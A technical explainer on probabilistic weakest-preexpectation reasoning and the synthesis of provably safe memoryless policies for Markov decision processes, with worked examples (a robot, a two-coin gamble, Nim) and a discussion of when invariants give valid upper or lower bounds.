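# Weakest-precondition reasoning for choosing policies in Markov decision processes, and what it can certify about learned agents

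## What are a policy, a safety bound and a weakest precondition?

Weakest-precondition reasoning is a way of proving facts about computer programs. It starts with a condition that should hold when a program finishes and works backwards, one instruction at a time, to the condition that has to hold at the start. The method dates from the 1970s and at first covered only ordinary programs. A later, probabilistic form covers programs that flip coins and produces a number, such as the chance that the program ends badly. In *Programmatic Strategy Synthesis*, Batz, Biskup and colleagues (2023) used this form to choose actions. They start with a limit on an expected outcome and a program that leaves some decisions open, then fill in those decisions so that the limit holds.

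A program with open decisions is one way to write a Markov decision process, the usual mathematical model for acting under chance. Most reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error, assumes such a model. But a rule of action produced by training has no derivation. Whether the backward calculation can still certify that rule depends on exactly what the calculation establishes and which object the result applies to.

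### Markov decision processes and policies

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model in which an agent picks an action in each state and then moves to a random next state with known probabilities. Formally, it has a countable set of states, some of them initial, a finite set of actions, and a function P(s, a, s′) that gives the probability of moving from state s to state s′ under action a. These probabilities add up to 1 over all s′ if a is available in s, and are all 0 otherwise. Every state has at least one available action.

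The running example is a robot that must cover a distance d along a straight path. It is adapted from *Multiobjective Preexpectation Reasoning for Probabilistic Programs* by Verscht, Mertens and colleagues (2026). A slow step covers 1 unit and has a failure probability of 0.05, while a fast step covers 2 units and has a failure probability of 0.3. The run ends when the robot fails or arrives. The states are the remaining distances and the two endings, and the only decision is whether to take a slow or a fast step.

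A policy, often called a strategy, scheduler or controller, is a rule for picking actions. In the most general definition, a policy maps the whole history of visited states to a probability distribution over the available actions. Under such a policy, the robot could toss a coin to choose between slow and fast, and could stop taking fast steps after surviving two of them. A memoryless deterministic policy depends only on the current state and always gives the same action there, so it amounts to a table with one action per state. Batz and colleagues look for policies of this kind.

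Fixing a memoryless deterministic policy π turns the model into a Markov chain, a process with no decisions, which moves from state s to state s′ with probability P(s, π(s), s′). A robot with 2 units to go can proceed in three ways. If it goes slowly at distance 2 and again at distance 1, it fails with probability 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0975. If it goes slowly first and then takes a fast step, it fails with probability 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.335. If it takes a single fast step from distance 2, it fails with probability 0.3.

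### Safety bounds

A quantitative safety bound is an upper limit on the probability of harm or on its expected amount. To state one, we attach a non-negative number to every final state. Batz and colleagues follow custom in calling this number a reward, though here it usually measures harm. The expected reward under a policy is the sum, over all finite paths that reach a final state, of each path's probability times the number at its end. If harmful final states are assigned 1 and all others 0, this sum is the probability of harm. If the numbers are repair costs, it is the expected repair cost.

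The safety bound sets a threshold for each initial state, and a policy satisfies the bound only if its expected harm from every initial state is at or below that state's threshold. Thresholds may differ between states, and for the robot they have to. A flat cap of 0.1 is feasible at distance 2, where only the slow-slow policy meets it. No policy meets it at distance 3, where the lowest possible failure probability, from taking three slow steps, is 1 − 0.95³, or about 0.143. A cap of 0.05 × d is feasible at every distance d, though from d = 20 onwards the cap is at least 1 and rules out no policy.

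A cap on expected cost permits a rare and enormous loss if the average stays low, which is a reason to cap the probability of the worst endings separately. The bounds that Batz and colleagues use concern how a run ends, so they exclude long-run averages and the more complicated requirements on infinite behaviour that engineers sometimes place on systems meant to run forever.

### Dijkstra's weakest precondition

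The backward calculation comes from Dijkstra (1975), in *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs*. A guarded command is a piece of program with a condition, its guard, in front of it. The piece may run only if the guard is true. Dijkstra's smallest example stores the larger of two numbers x and y in m:

```
if  x ≥ y  →  m := x
 □  y ≥ x  →  m := y
fi
```

When x and y are equal, both guards are true and either branch may run. This choice is nondeterministic, which means that the program allows more than one branch and assigns no probabilities to them. Dijkstra admitted to "considerable mental resistance" before he could take such programs seriously, because he was used to unreliable hardware, where a program that behaved differently on a second run usually meant the machine was broken.

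For a program S and a desired final condition R (the postcondition), the weakest precondition wp(S, R) is the condition that holds in exactly those initial states from which S is certain to finish with R true. It is called "weakest" because it excludes none of those states. Tony Hoare's earlier logic of programs used preconditions that were sufficient to rule out a wrong result, but a program started in a state that satisfied them could still run forever. Dijkstra wanted a condition that was necessary as well as sufficient, and that also guaranteed termination.

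For the maximum program, R requires that m equal x or y and be at least as large as both. To find the weakest precondition of the assignment m := x, replace m by x throughout R. This gives "x = x or x = y, and x ≥ x, and x ≥ y", which simplifies to x ≥ y. Dijkstra used this condition as the assignment's guard. The same substitution for m := y gives the guard y ≥ x. At least one guard holds in every state, so the program is complete and correct. Batz and colleagues derive guards the same way, by calculation, to turn open decisions into a policy.

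Two more of Dijkstra's rules matter later. For a sequence S1; S2, the weakest precondition of S2 becomes the postcondition of S1. For a guarded choice, at least one guard must be true, and every branch with a true guard must lead to R, because any of those branches could run.

### From true or false to numbers

This calculus is useless for the robot. Under any policy, the robot has some chance of failing from any positive distance, so no starting state guarantees safe arrival and the weakest precondition is "false". It is more useful to ask how likely the robot is to arrive safely.

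Kozen (1983), in *A Probabilistic PDL*, used numbers in place of truth values, for programs with coin flips instead of nondeterministic choice. Morgan, McIver and colleagues (1995), in *Probabilistic predicate transformers*, handled both probabilistic and nondeterministic choice in one calculus, and McIver and Morgan's 2005 book became the standard reference. True becomes 1 and false becomes 0, so a condition becomes a function from states to numbers, and such functions may also take other non-negative values. Morgan (1998), in *The Generalised Substitution Language extended to probabilistic programs*, describes such a function as recording how much each state is "worth".

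A postexpectation is a function on final states. The weakest preexpectation gives, for each initial state, the expected value of the postexpectation after the program has run. Both names are a little unfortunate, as Batz and colleagues concede, because an "expectation" in this literature is a function on states and not an average. A condition in square brackets, such as [x ≥ 0], stands for the function that is 1 where the condition holds and 0 elsewhere. When the postexpectation has this form, the weakest preexpectation gives a probability for each initial state.

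What follows depends on distinguishing coin flips from nondeterministic choices. Kaminski (2019), in *Advanced Weakest Precondition Calculi for Probabilistic Programs*, explains the difference with two bets. The first is on a fair coin landing heads ten times in a row. The chance is 1 in 1,024, so it is sensible to bet against it. In the second, a blindfolded oracle announces the result of each toss, and the bet is on ten correct announcements. The oracle may be guessing, or may have an informant. Unless we know how the oracle produces its answers, we can't assign a probability to ten correct announcements and know only that they are possible.

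The programming language for these models is the probabilistic guarded command language, pGCL, which is Dijkstra's language with a coin flip added. Its rules work backwards from a postexpectation f:

| Piece of program | Value before it runs |
|---|---|
| x := E | f, with E in place of x |
| C1; C2 | the value of C2 for f, used as the postexpectation of C1 |
| C1 with probability p, otherwise C2 | p × (value of C1) + (1 − p) × (value of C2) |
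| guarded choice, demonic | the smallest value among branches whose guard is true |
| guarded choice, angelic | the largest value among branches whose guard is true |

Here pGCL requires that at least one guard always be true. A further rule defines a loop's value as the limit over ever more unrollings, and bounding that limit is the hard part in practice.

In one of Morgan's examples, a program sets x to −y with probability 1/3 and to y otherwise. To find the probability that x ends up non-negative, we substitute for x in [x ≥ 0], which gives [−y ≥ 0] in the first branch and [y ≥ 0] in the second. The weighted sum is 1/3 for negative y, 1 for y = 0 and 2/3 for positive y. Now suppose that, because of manufacturing tolerance, the true probability of the first branch lies anywhere between 1/3 and 3/4. Morgan writes this as a nondeterministic choice between the two extremes and takes the minimum.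 For positive y, the probability that a buyer of the device can count on falls to 1/4.

The minimum is called demonic because Morgan pictures an opponent who makes the desired result as unlikely as possible. This fits when f measures something good, but the roles reverse when f measures harm. The demonic minimum is then the least harm any policy can achieve, and the angelic maximum is the harm under the worst policy. Kaminski notes the same reversal for running times, where the "angelic" value is the worst case. A designer who controls the choices and wants a safe policy therefore computes the demonic value of harm. If an adversary controls the choices, or if nobody has decided yet, the angelic value is the safe bound to quote.

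A second trap is that the minimal probabilities of an event and its complement need not add up to 1. *Understanding Probabilistic Programs*, by Katoen, Gretz and colleagues, gives a program that first sets i to 2j or 2j + 1, with no rule for which, and then adds 1 with probability 1/3 or 2 with probability 2/3. The minimal probability that i ends up odd is 1/3, and so is the minimal probability that it ends up even. These add up to only 2/3 because different policies achieve them. Similarly, subtracting the robot's minimal chance of safe arrival from 1 gives its maximal chance of failure, not the lowest chance of failure that a good policy could achieve.

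### A worked example

Batz and colleagues illustrate the calculus with a program that adds either 2 or 4 to y, with equal probability, and then copies y to x. To find the expected final value of x, we take x as the postexpectation. The calculation below reads from the bottom up, with the intermediate values on the right.

```
                                      y + 3
with probability 1/2 { y := y + 2 }   (this branch: y + 2)
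otherwise            { y := y + 4 }   (this branch: y + 4)
                                      y
x := y
                                      x
```

The last instruction copies y to x, so we replace x with y. The first branch of the coin flip then gives y + 2, and the second gives y + 4. Their average is y + 3, so the expected final value of x is the initial value of y plus 3.

The result is a formula that covers all of the infinitely many initial values of y, and we derived it without simulation. This is the method's main advantage over listing states in a table. For an MDP with finitely many states, linear programming can find a suitable policy in polynomial time, but it does not in general apply to MDPs with infinitely many.

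If a nondeterministic choice between y := 1 and y := 4 precedes the program, and both guards are true, substituting into y + 3 gives 4 for the first branch and 7 for the second. The first branch therefore attains the demonic value, 4, and the second attains the angelic value, 7.

### Why the calculation is about an MDP

Every pGCL program describes an MDP. A state consists of the part of the program still to run and the current values of the variables. Coin flips determine the transition probabilities, and guarded choices are the decisions. When the program ends, the reward is the value of the postexpectation in the final state.

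From every initial state, a program's demonic weakest preexpectation equals the smallest expected reward over all policies of its MDP, including policies that use memory or randomize, and the angelic one equals the largest. If the program has no open choices, its MDP is a Markov chain and both values equal the expected reward there. *Operational versus weakest pre-expectation semantics for the probabilistic guarded command language*, by Gretz, Katoen and McIver, proves the correspondence between preexpectations and expected rewards. aurora-dtu's *probabilistic Guarded Command Language (pGCL)* contains a proof for a variant of pGCL in the proof checker Lean. Because of this correspondence, the result of a backward pass over the program text is also a statement about policies.

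By convention, a run that never ends collects nothing and counts as 0. This is cautious when the postexpectation measures a good outcome, but lenient when it measures harm, because a policy could satisfy any cap on harmful endings by never finishing. Kaminski also describes a "liberal" variant, for values between 0 and 1, that adds the probability of running forever to the result. With harm as the postexpectation, this variant counts endless runs as harmful. The robot cannot satisfy a cap by running forever, because each step shortens the remaining distance and every run stops after at most d steps.

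### The robot as a program

In pGCL the robot looks like this, with d for the distance still to go and f for failure. Subtraction stops at 0.

```
f := 0;
while f = 0 and d > 0 {
    if  true → { d := d − 2;   (fast)
                 with probability 0.3  { f := 1 } otherwise { f := 0 } }
     □  true → { d := d − 1;   (slow)
                 with probability 0.05 { f := 1 } otherwise { f := 0 } }
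}
```

Both guards are "true", so either step is always allowed and the program contains no policy yet. We want the probability of ending in failure, so the postexpectation is [f = 1]. For a single pass through the loop, the rules give 0.3 for the fast branch and 0.05 for the slow one, so the demonic value is 0.05 and the angelic value is 0.3. At distance 1, one step of either kind ends the run, so these values also hold for the whole run. At greater distances, a fast step also saves a later step and its risk, so the comparison has to include the rest of the loop.

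Verscht and colleagues study the trade-off between arriving and saving time, so their program has a time budget and a position p that counts up to a goal g. Their arrival objective is p ≥ g. As in the version above, the robot moves before the coin flip determines whether it fails, so a robot that breaks down on its last step still satisfies p ≥ g. A fast step from 2 units away therefore satisfies the objective with probability 1. The best policy for this objective is to go slowly until the remaining distance is at most 2, then take a fast step. If the goal is at least 2 units away, this policy succeeds with probability 0.95^(g − 2).

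The same policy looks much worse when measured by [f = 1]. From distance 2 it fails with probability 0.3, compared with 0.0975 for two slow steps. The policy's figure under each postexpectation is correct, but only [f = 1] counts a breakdown at the finish line as harm.

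## How does the calculation pick an action in every state?

The backward pass produces one number for each branch of an open choice. The demonic rule keeps the smaller number but does not record which branch it came from. Batz and colleagues keep that information by writing the comparison into the guards, so that a branch stays open only in states where its value is no worse than the alternative's. The original program with these stricter guards is the policy.

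### Programs without loops

Suppose a choice has the guards A and B, and the backward pass gives the value a for the first branch and b for the second. If the numbers measure harm, the new guards are:

```
first branch:    A  and  (if B holds, then a ≤ b)
second branch:   B  and  (if A holds, then b ≤ a)
```

If only one of the old guards holds in a state, the program still takes that guard's branch. If both hold, the branch with the lower value stays available. At least one of the two inequalities is always true, so the program always has a branch to take. When higher values are better, both inequalities are reversed.

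For a robot with 2 units to go, we can write out the whole run without a loop. The values on the right are failure probabilities.

```

0.0975
if  true → { fast step }                  (0.3)
 □  true → { slow step;                   (0.0975)
             if still working:
                if  true → { fast step }  (0.3)
                 □  true → { slow step }  (0.05)
           }
```

The calculation starts at the last choice, because the value of a slow first step depends on what the robot does at distance 1. At that distance, the guard of the fast step becomes 0.3 ≤ 0.05, which is false, and the guard of the slow step is true. The remaining risk at distance 1 is therefore 0.05, which gives a slow first step the value 0.0975, as before. This is below the fast step's 0.3, so again only the slow step's guard is true, and the policy is to go slowly twice.

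The branch values in this example are plain numbers, so each new guard is either "true" or "false". Usually the values are formulas in the program's variables, and the guards become conditions on the state. One of the paper's examples copies either y or z to x, with both guards true, and then sets x to 0 or doubles it with equal probability. The expected final value of x is y after the first branch and z after the second. To minimize it, the new guards are y ≤ z for the first branch and y ≥ z for the second. Apart from the variable names, the resulting choice is Dijkstra's maximum program with the inequalities reversed.

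When y equals z, both guards still hold and the choice stays open. Batz and colleagues deliberately leave such ties alone, and call the program permissive because it rules out no more than it has to. In their terms, one program implements another if they differ only in their guards, the first program's guards are at least as strict, and at least one branch of every choice stays open in every state. A determinization is an implementation with no open choices left. Closing branches leaves fewer policies, so it cannot lower the smallest achievable value. Batz and colleagues prove that for loop-free programs, the tightening described above leaves this value unchanged, as does any way of breaking the ties afterwards. The value stays the same because every branch left open attains the minimum, whether it is strictly better or tied.

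A loop-free program therefore has a policy within a given threshold exactly when its demonic value is at or below that threshold in every initial state. In that case, the tightened program is such a policy. We can always write down the guards, but depending on the arithmetic involved, there may be no algorithm that can decide whether the demonic value meets the threshold.

The Monty Hall problem includes both a tied choice and a choice with one better action. A prize is behind one of three curtains, each equally likely. A contestant picks a curtain, the host opens another that hides nothing, and the contestant may then switch to the third. The backward pass gives a winning probability of 2/3 for switching and 1/3 for staying, so it rules out staying. The three options for the first pick have equal values, so it keeps all of them.

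The order of the instructions affects which guards the rule produces. In the paper's program, the contestant decides whether to switch before the program places the prize. If that decision came at the end, the rule would produce guards that test whether the prize is behind the chosen curtain, and the contestant would win every time. This is because a guard may use any variable the program has already set, including ones a real player cannot see. The guarantee is therefore only useful for agents that can observe what the guards test.

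### Superinvariants and Park induction

When a program has a loop, the backward pass has no last choice to start from. The robot's program allows any starting distance, so unrolling the loop a fixed number of times can't cover every case. We instead need to start with a function that estimates the harm still to come from every state.

Take a loop with guard G, a body, and a postexpectation h. For any function X of the state, let Φ(X) be the function that equals h where G is false and, where G is true, equals the value of one pass through the body with X as the postexpectation. In other words, Φ(X) is the expected harm if the loop runs at most one more iteration and X then stands in for the rest. A function I with non-negative values is

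```
a superinvariant  if  Φ(I) ≤ I  in every state,
a subinvariant    if  Φ(I) ≥ I  in every state.
```

The value of the body can be demonic or angelic, and each version has its own invariants. The demonic version is the right one for finding a safe policy. A demonic superinvariant satisfies the inequality as long as each choice has some branch that does not increase the expected value of I.

A superinvariant I is an upper bound on the value of the whole loop. This rule is called Park induction, after David Park, who published the general principle in 1969. To prove it, note that the value of the loop is the limit of the sequence 0, Φ(0), Φ(Φ(0)) and so on, in which the term with n applications of Φ counts only runs that finish in fewer than n iterations. The first term is at most I because I is never negative. A larger input to Φ never gives a smaller output, so Φ(0) ≤ Φ(I), and Φ(I) ≤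 I by the definition of a superinvariant. Repeating this step shows that every later term is also at most I, and therefore so is the limit.

The rule lets us prove a claim about infinitely many iterations by checking a single iteration. The check must hold in every state, including states that the loop never reaches from the starting states of interest.

### From a superinvariant to a policy

Suppose we want a policy whose expected harm stays at or below a threshold. The method of Batz and colleagues starts with a demonic superinvariant I that does not exceed the threshold in any state. Finding one is undecidable in general, and the method takes I as given. It then tightens the guards inside the loop body exactly as in a loop-free program, but with I as the postexpectation of the body.

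The tightening works because, in each state, every way of breaking the ties gives the body the same value with respect to I as the demonic value it had before the tightening. Φ(I) is therefore the same function for both loops, so Φ(I) ≤ I still holds and I is a superinvariant of the new loop. By Park induction, the new loop's expected harm is at most I and hence within the threshold. The policy is correct by construction and needs no later verification. It is also memoryless, since the guards refer only to the current values of the variables.

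For the robot, the natural candidate for I is 1 if the robot has failed and 1 − 0.95^d if it is still working with d units to go. When the loop ends, the robot has failed, or it has arrived with d = 0. The candidate gives 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, in agreement with [f = 1]. For a working robot with d ≥ 1, one pass through the body gives these values:

```
slow step:   0.05 + 0.95 × (1 − 0.95^(d−1))  =  1 − 0.95^d
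fast step:   0.3  + 0.7  × (1 − 0.95^(d−2))  =  1 − 0.7 × 0.95^(d−2)     for d ≥ 2
             0.3                                                         for d = 1
```

The slow value is smaller at every distance. From distance 2 onwards, this is because the chance of surviving two slow steps, 0.95² = 0.9025, is greater than the chance of surviving one fast step, 0.7. At distance 1, the slow value is 0.05 and the fast value is 0.3. The minimum is therefore 1 − 0.95^d, which is I, so the inequality holds with equality. The calculation sets the guard of the fast step to false and the guard of the slow step to true. The resulting policy goes slowly in every state and fails with probability at most 1 − 0.95^d.

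A superinvariant can be looser than this one, and a looser one may lead to a different policy. The first section considered a cap of 0.05 × d. That cap is itself a superinvariant if we again use 1 for a failed robot, because a slow step gives 0.0475d + 0.0025, which is at most 0.05d whenever d ≥ 1. For d ≥ 2, a fast step gives 0.035d + 0.23. At distance 18 the slow step still has the smaller value (0.8575 against 0.86), but at distance 19 the fast step does (0.895 against 0.905). The tightened program therefore takes fast steps from distance 19 onwards. Starting at 19, it fails with probability about 0.707, compared with about 0.623 for going slowly all the way. Both figures are below the cap of 0.95. The construction guarantees only the bound that I gives, so a policy can be correct by construction and still have a higher failure probability than necessary.

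Changing the postexpectation can also reverse the guards. In the version by Verscht and colleagues, the time budget starts at the distance g and each step uses one unit. If the aim is to maximize the time left when the run ends, the calculation rules out the slow branch in every state. The expected time left is then g − (10/3) × (1 − 0.7^⌈g/2⌉), where ⌈g/2⌉ is half of g rounded up. Early breakdowns contribute to this figure, because a robot that fails on its first step has used only one unit.

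A single inequality can specify an action for each of infinitely many values of a variable x. In another example by Batz and colleagues, each iteration flips a fair coin and, depending on the result, either stops the loop or lets the policy choose between squaring x and adding 1 to it. The expected final value of x may exceed the initial value by at most 1. They use a superinvariant that equals x + 1 while the loop runs and x once it has stopped. Its value is x² + 1 after squaring and x + 2 after adding, so the new guard for squaring is x² ≤ x + 1. For non-negative x, this means x ≤ (1 + √5)/2, or about 1.618.

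If loops are nested, each needs its own invariant. The inner loop takes the outer invariant as its postexpectation, and the inner bound must be tight enough for the outer inequality to hold. The paper gives an example program that starts with x = 0 and chooses between two settings in each round. After the choice, a fair coin either ends the program or starts an inner loop. The inner loop adds y to x three times on average under the first setting, and adds z once on average under the second. The proven bound on the final value of x is the smaller of 3y and z, and the branch values in the paper lead to the guards 3y ≤ z for the first setting and 3y ≥ z for the second. The printed program has 6y instead of 3y. With y = 1 and z = 4, the printed guards select the second setting and the expected result is 4, which is above the bound of 3. The 6y looks like a slip in simplifying the formulas. The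 theorem covers only the guards that the rules generate, so a guard edited by hand has to be checked separately.

### A gamble with two coins

The gamble is the paper's clearest example of a policy that must choose different actions in different states. A player needs N tokens to win a prize. In each round the player chooses one of two coins to flip, and tails loses the game immediately. Heads has probability p on the first coin and earns one token, while on the second coin it has probability q and earns two.

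Let p = 0.8 and q = 0.7. The table gives the probability of winning if the player flips the named coin now and plays as well as possible afterwards.

| Tokens needed | One-token coin | Two-token coin | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | one-token coin |
| 2 | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | 0.7 | two-token coin |
| 3 | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 | both |
| 4 | 0.8 × 0.56 = 0.448 | 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 | two-token coin |

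When three tokens are needed, the best strategy uses each coin once, in either order, and wins with probability 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Always using the one-token coin wins with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and always using the two-token coin wins with probability 0.7² = 0.49. The coins tie at 3, and either can be flipped first because the guards at 2 and 1 then allow only the other coin for the second flip.

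A table like this covers one pair of coins and a few token counts. Batz and colleagues instead give a superinvariant for the probability of losing, a formula in p, q, N and the number of tokens held. If q is below p², two flips of the one-token coin beat one flip of the other, so the player should always use the one-token coin. If q is at least p, the two-token coin is always right. In between, as with p = 0.8 and q = 0.7, the formula has one factor q for every pair of missing tokens and one factor p if the number of missing tokens is odd. In this range, according to slides from a 2024 talk by Batz and colleagues, the player may use the one-token coin when that number is odd and the two-token coin when it is at least two. A single program therefore contains the policy for every prize and every pair of coins in the range.

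The superinvariant alone shows that the player loses with at most the stated probability. To show that no policy does better, we also need a lower bound on the probability of losing. The same formula is also a lower bound here, because it is a subinvariant and the game ends after at most N rounds.

### Why lower bounds need more

Every superinvariant is an upper bound, but not every subinvariant is a lower bound. *Aiming Low Is Harder* (Hark, Kaminski and colleagues, 2019) studies why a subinvariant can fail to be a lower bound and which extra conditions ensure that it is one.

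The simplest counterexample is a loop that does nothing forever. With the constant 1 as the postexpectation, the loop's value is its probability of terminating, which is 0. One pass through the empty body changes nothing, so Φ(X) = X for every X. The constant 1 is therefore a subinvariant, but it is not a lower bound on the loop's value.

The same fault appears in the robot example if we add a third action, waiting, which leaves the state unchanged. Suppose we maximize the probability of safe arrival, with postexpectation [f = 0], and choose a candidate that is 1 for a working robot and 0 for a failed one. Waiting keeps the candidate at 1, so the candidate is an angelic subinvariant. The fast and slow actions both have values below 1, so tightening the guards with this candidate rules them out. The remaining policy is to wait forever, and its claimed success probability is 1 although the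 true probability is 0.

The upper bound on harm remains correct under the same test. With [f = 1] as the postexpectation, the function that is 0 for a working robot and 1 for a failed one is a superinvariant, and the construction again selects waiting whenever the robot is working and short of its goal. The bound correctly implies that the robot never fails. An upper bound on harm needs no proof of termination because endless runs count as 0.

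To see where the asymmetry comes from, stop the loop after some number of iterations. A superinvariant and a subinvariant then satisfy, respectively:

```
I at the start  ≥  (contribution of finished runs)  +  (I on the runs still going)
I at the start  ≤  (contribution of finished runs)  +  (I on the runs still going)
```

As the number of iterations grows, the first term on the right approaches the value of the loop. We can drop the second term from the upper line because it is never negative, so the inequality still holds. Hark and colleagues trace this to Fatou's lemma, a standard result about limits of expected values. For the lower line, we need a separate argument that the second term vanishes in the limit.

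Even when a loop stops with probability 1, a subinvariant can exceed the true expected value. Hark and colleagues give a loop that flips a fair coin and either stops or adds 1 to b, while a counter k goes up by 1 in each iteration. The loop stops with probability 1, after two iterations on average, and the expected final value of b is its starting value plus 1. The function that equals b + 1 + 2^k while the loop runs, and b once it has stopped, is a subinvariant. The excess 2^k doubles with each iteration while the chance of still running halves, so the expected excess stays constant and checking a single iteration doesn't reveal it. Starting from k = 10, the function exceeds the true expected value by 1,024, so it is not a lower bound. It is also a superinvariant, and is a correct but useless upper bound.

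Hark and colleagues adapt the optional stopping theorem, which gives conditions for stopping a random process without changing its expected value. Suppose a loop has no open choices and its body terminates with probability 1. A subinvariant is then a lower bound if it meets all the conditions in any one row below.

| How the loop ends | What else must hold |
|---|---|
| Within a number of iterations fixed by the starting state | All values stay finite after any number of applications of Φ |
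| After a finite number of iterations on average | The subinvariant equals the postexpectation in final states, its expected change in one iteration stays below a constant, and Φ(I) is finite |
| With probability 1 (almost-sure termination) | The subinvariant and the postexpectation both stay below a constant |

The rule in the last row is the usual one for claims such as "the robot arrives with probability at least 0.9", because probabilities never exceed 1. It requires almost-sure termination and a bounded subinvariant. For loops that may run forever, Hark and colleagues restate an older rule by McIver and Morgan. This rule applies when the postexpectation is bounded and the subinvariant has only the values 0 and 1 and agrees with the postexpectation in final states. Multiplying the subinvariant by the loop's probability of terminating then gives a valid lower bound. For the waiting robot,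 that product is 0 at every positive distance, which is the correct value.

Hark and colleagues left programs with open choices for future work. Batz and colleagues handle these programs by first tightening the guards, then applying Hark and colleagues' result to the determinization. Their conditions require the original program to terminate under every policy, so it still terminates after branches are closed. The subinvariant remains valid for the same reason the superinvariant did. The robot with a waiting action does not meet the termination requirement, but the original robot does, because its runs always end. Its function 1 − 0.95^d satisfies Φ(I) = I, so it is also a lower bound, which proves that no policy has a smaller failure probability.

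A variant of the gamble shows why the middle row matters. The coins are the same, and only the scoring of endings changes. The player now plays until the first tails and keeps the tokens collected up to then. The winnings have no limit, so the condition for bounded values does not apply. But as long as p and q are below 1, the game lasts a finite number of rounds on average, and the expected winnings change by a limited amount per round. Batz and colleagues derive a policy that earns at least the larger of p/(1 − p) and 2q/(1 − q) tokens on average. With p = 0.8 and q = 0.7, these are 4 and about 4.67, so the two-token coin is the right choice in every round.

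### Nim against a random opponent

The paper's main example of a lower bound is a version of the game Nim. N tokens lie on a table, two players take turns removing one, two or three, and whoever takes the last token loses. Player 1 chooses each number with equal probability, and Player 2 needs a policy.

The position to avoid on one's own turn is one where the number of remaining tokens leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4. The subinvariant gives the following lower bounds on player 2's chance of winning:

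| Whose turn | Remainder 1 | Any other remainder |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 (random) | 1 | 2/3 |
| Player 2 | 0 | 1 |

The 2/3 comes from a single random move by player 1. Exactly one of the three options leaves player 2 in the bad position, and the subinvariant assigns that case 0. Tightening the guards then gives the textbook strategy, which is to take whichever of one, two or three tokens leaves the opponent with remainder 1. In the bad position, all three moves have equal values under the subinvariant, so the guards still allow all of them. The game ends after at most N moves and the values never exceed 1, so the conditions for a lower bound hold.

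Batz and colleagues say in their introduction that player 2 wins with probability at least 2/3 for every N. This is right if the random player moves first. If player 2 moves first with a remainder of 1, the bound is 0, and with a single token left player 2 is certain to lose. In larger bad positions the bound is too low. With five tokens left, any move by player 2 leaves a random opponent who errs two times out of three, so the true chance is 2/3. When player 1 starts with six tokens, the true chance is 2/3 + 1/3 × 2/3 = 8/9. In these cases the policy does better than its certificate, the opposite of what happens with the waiting robot.

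### What the method can find

The method is complete for upper bounds, meaning that for every program and postexpectation there are loop invariants with which the construction yields a policy that attains the smallest possible expected value. These invariants are the exact values of the loops. Completeness guarantees that they exist but doesn't provide a way to find them. Batz and colleagues write in their slides that the problem "reduces to invariant synthesis".

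If nobody finds a suitable superinvariant, either no policy meets the bound or the search missed a function that would have proved that one does. Exhaustive search cannot settle the question in general. Kaminski showed that a computer can list all valid lower bounds on the expected values of probabilistic programs but not all valid upper bounds, even though upper bounds have the simple proof rule. Unrolling a loop further produces ever better lower bounds because it counts unfinished runs as 0, while an upper bound has to account for every run that has not finished yet.

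The method cannot be complete for lower bounds, since some programs have no policy that attains the largest expected value, as the next section explains. But Batz and colleagues prove completeness for programs that terminate with probability 1 under every policy, if the postexpectation is bounded. This result covers every question about the probability of a good ending in such a program. They leave open which programs the stronger conditions cover completely when the quantity is unbounded, like the winnings in the second gamble.

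## Is one memoryless deterministic policy enough?

Batz and colleagues' construction produces only memoryless deterministic policies. An agent could also use its history or randomize its choices, so the restriction might exclude a better policy. For a single expected value, the best memoryless deterministic policy does as well or nearly as well as any other. It can do much worse when a safety cap has to hold alongside a second goal, or when the agent cannot see the whole state.

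### A single expected value

If the set of actions is finite, some memoryless deterministic policy minimizes expected harm from every initial state, even when there are infinitely many states. Batz and colleagues take this result from the MDP literature, and their own theory implies it for pGCL programs. With infinitely many actions, an optimal policy may not exist. For example, if the nth action causes harm with probability 1/n, there is always another action that is less likely to cause harm.

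The proof resembles the construction for loops, with the smallest achievable harm from each state as the superinvariant.

When the aim is to maximize an expected value, an optimal memoryless deterministic policy exists in every finite model. Infinite models are different, as a short loop without any coin flips shows:

```
while c ≠ 0 {
    if  true → { n := n + 1 }   (continue)
     □  true → { c := 0 }       (stop)
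}
```

The payoff at the end is n/(n + 1). The agent can bring it as close to 1 as it likes by continuing for long enough, so the supremum of the expected payoff is 1. No policy reaches it, because every run that stops earns less than 1 and a run that never stops earns 0. An agent that picks the best-looking action in each state earns nothing, like the robot that waits. Continuing keeps the achievable value at 1 and stopping brings it below 1, so the agent always continues.

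A policy that stops as soon as n is at least 999 earns at least 0.999 from every initial state in which the loop is running. Donald Ornstein proved in 1969 that such near-optimal policies exist whenever the largest expected reward is finite from every initial state. For any ε above 0, one memoryless deterministic policy earns at least 1 − ε times the largest expected reward from all initial states at once. (Batz and colleagues print this inequality the wrong way round, which makes it trivially true.) If any optimal policy exists, a memoryless deterministic one does too. Probabilities always meet the finiteness condition. For the probability of reaching a target, *Parity Objectives in Countable MDPs* (2017) gives the shortfall as a difference, with the policy coming within ε of the best probability from every state.

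Without the finiteness condition, a randomized policy can be infinitely better than any memoryless deterministic one. Suppose an agent starts at n = 1 and at each n either stops, for a payoff of 2^n, or moves to n + 1. If it decides by tossing a fair coin, it stops at n with probability 1/2^n. Each n therefore adds 1 to the expected payoff, and the total is infinite. A memoryless deterministic policy either stops at one particular n, for a finite payoff, or never stops. For any fixed threshold, a policy that stops late enough still meets it. But in an MDP that Ornstein found, no memoryless deterministic policy meets such a threshold from every initial state. The largest expected reward is infinite from all of them, but each such policy earns almost nothing from some.

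In infinite games where the agent and an opponent move at the same time, a near-optimal policy may have to randomize. According to *Memoryless Strategies in Stochastic Reachability Games* (2024), memoryless policies can still come close to the best probability of reaching a target if the opponent has finitely many actions, but the right policy depends on the starting state. With one bit of memory, a single policy can come close from every starting state.

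### A safety cap with a second goal

Most agents have a task as well as a safety limit. Suppose action A earns 1 and causes harm with probability 0.2, while action B earns 0 and never causes harm. The agent acts once, and the cap on the probability of harm is 0.1. A exceeds the cap, so the best deterministic policy is B, which earns 0. An agent that takes A with probability x earns x on average and causes harm with probability 0.2x. The cap allows x up to 0.5, so the best randomized policy takes each action with probability 0.5 and earns 0.5 on average.

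This is a small constrained MDP, which is an MDP with a reward to maximize and caps on one or more expected costs. Linear programming can still find the best policy in finite models, but that policy may have to randomize.

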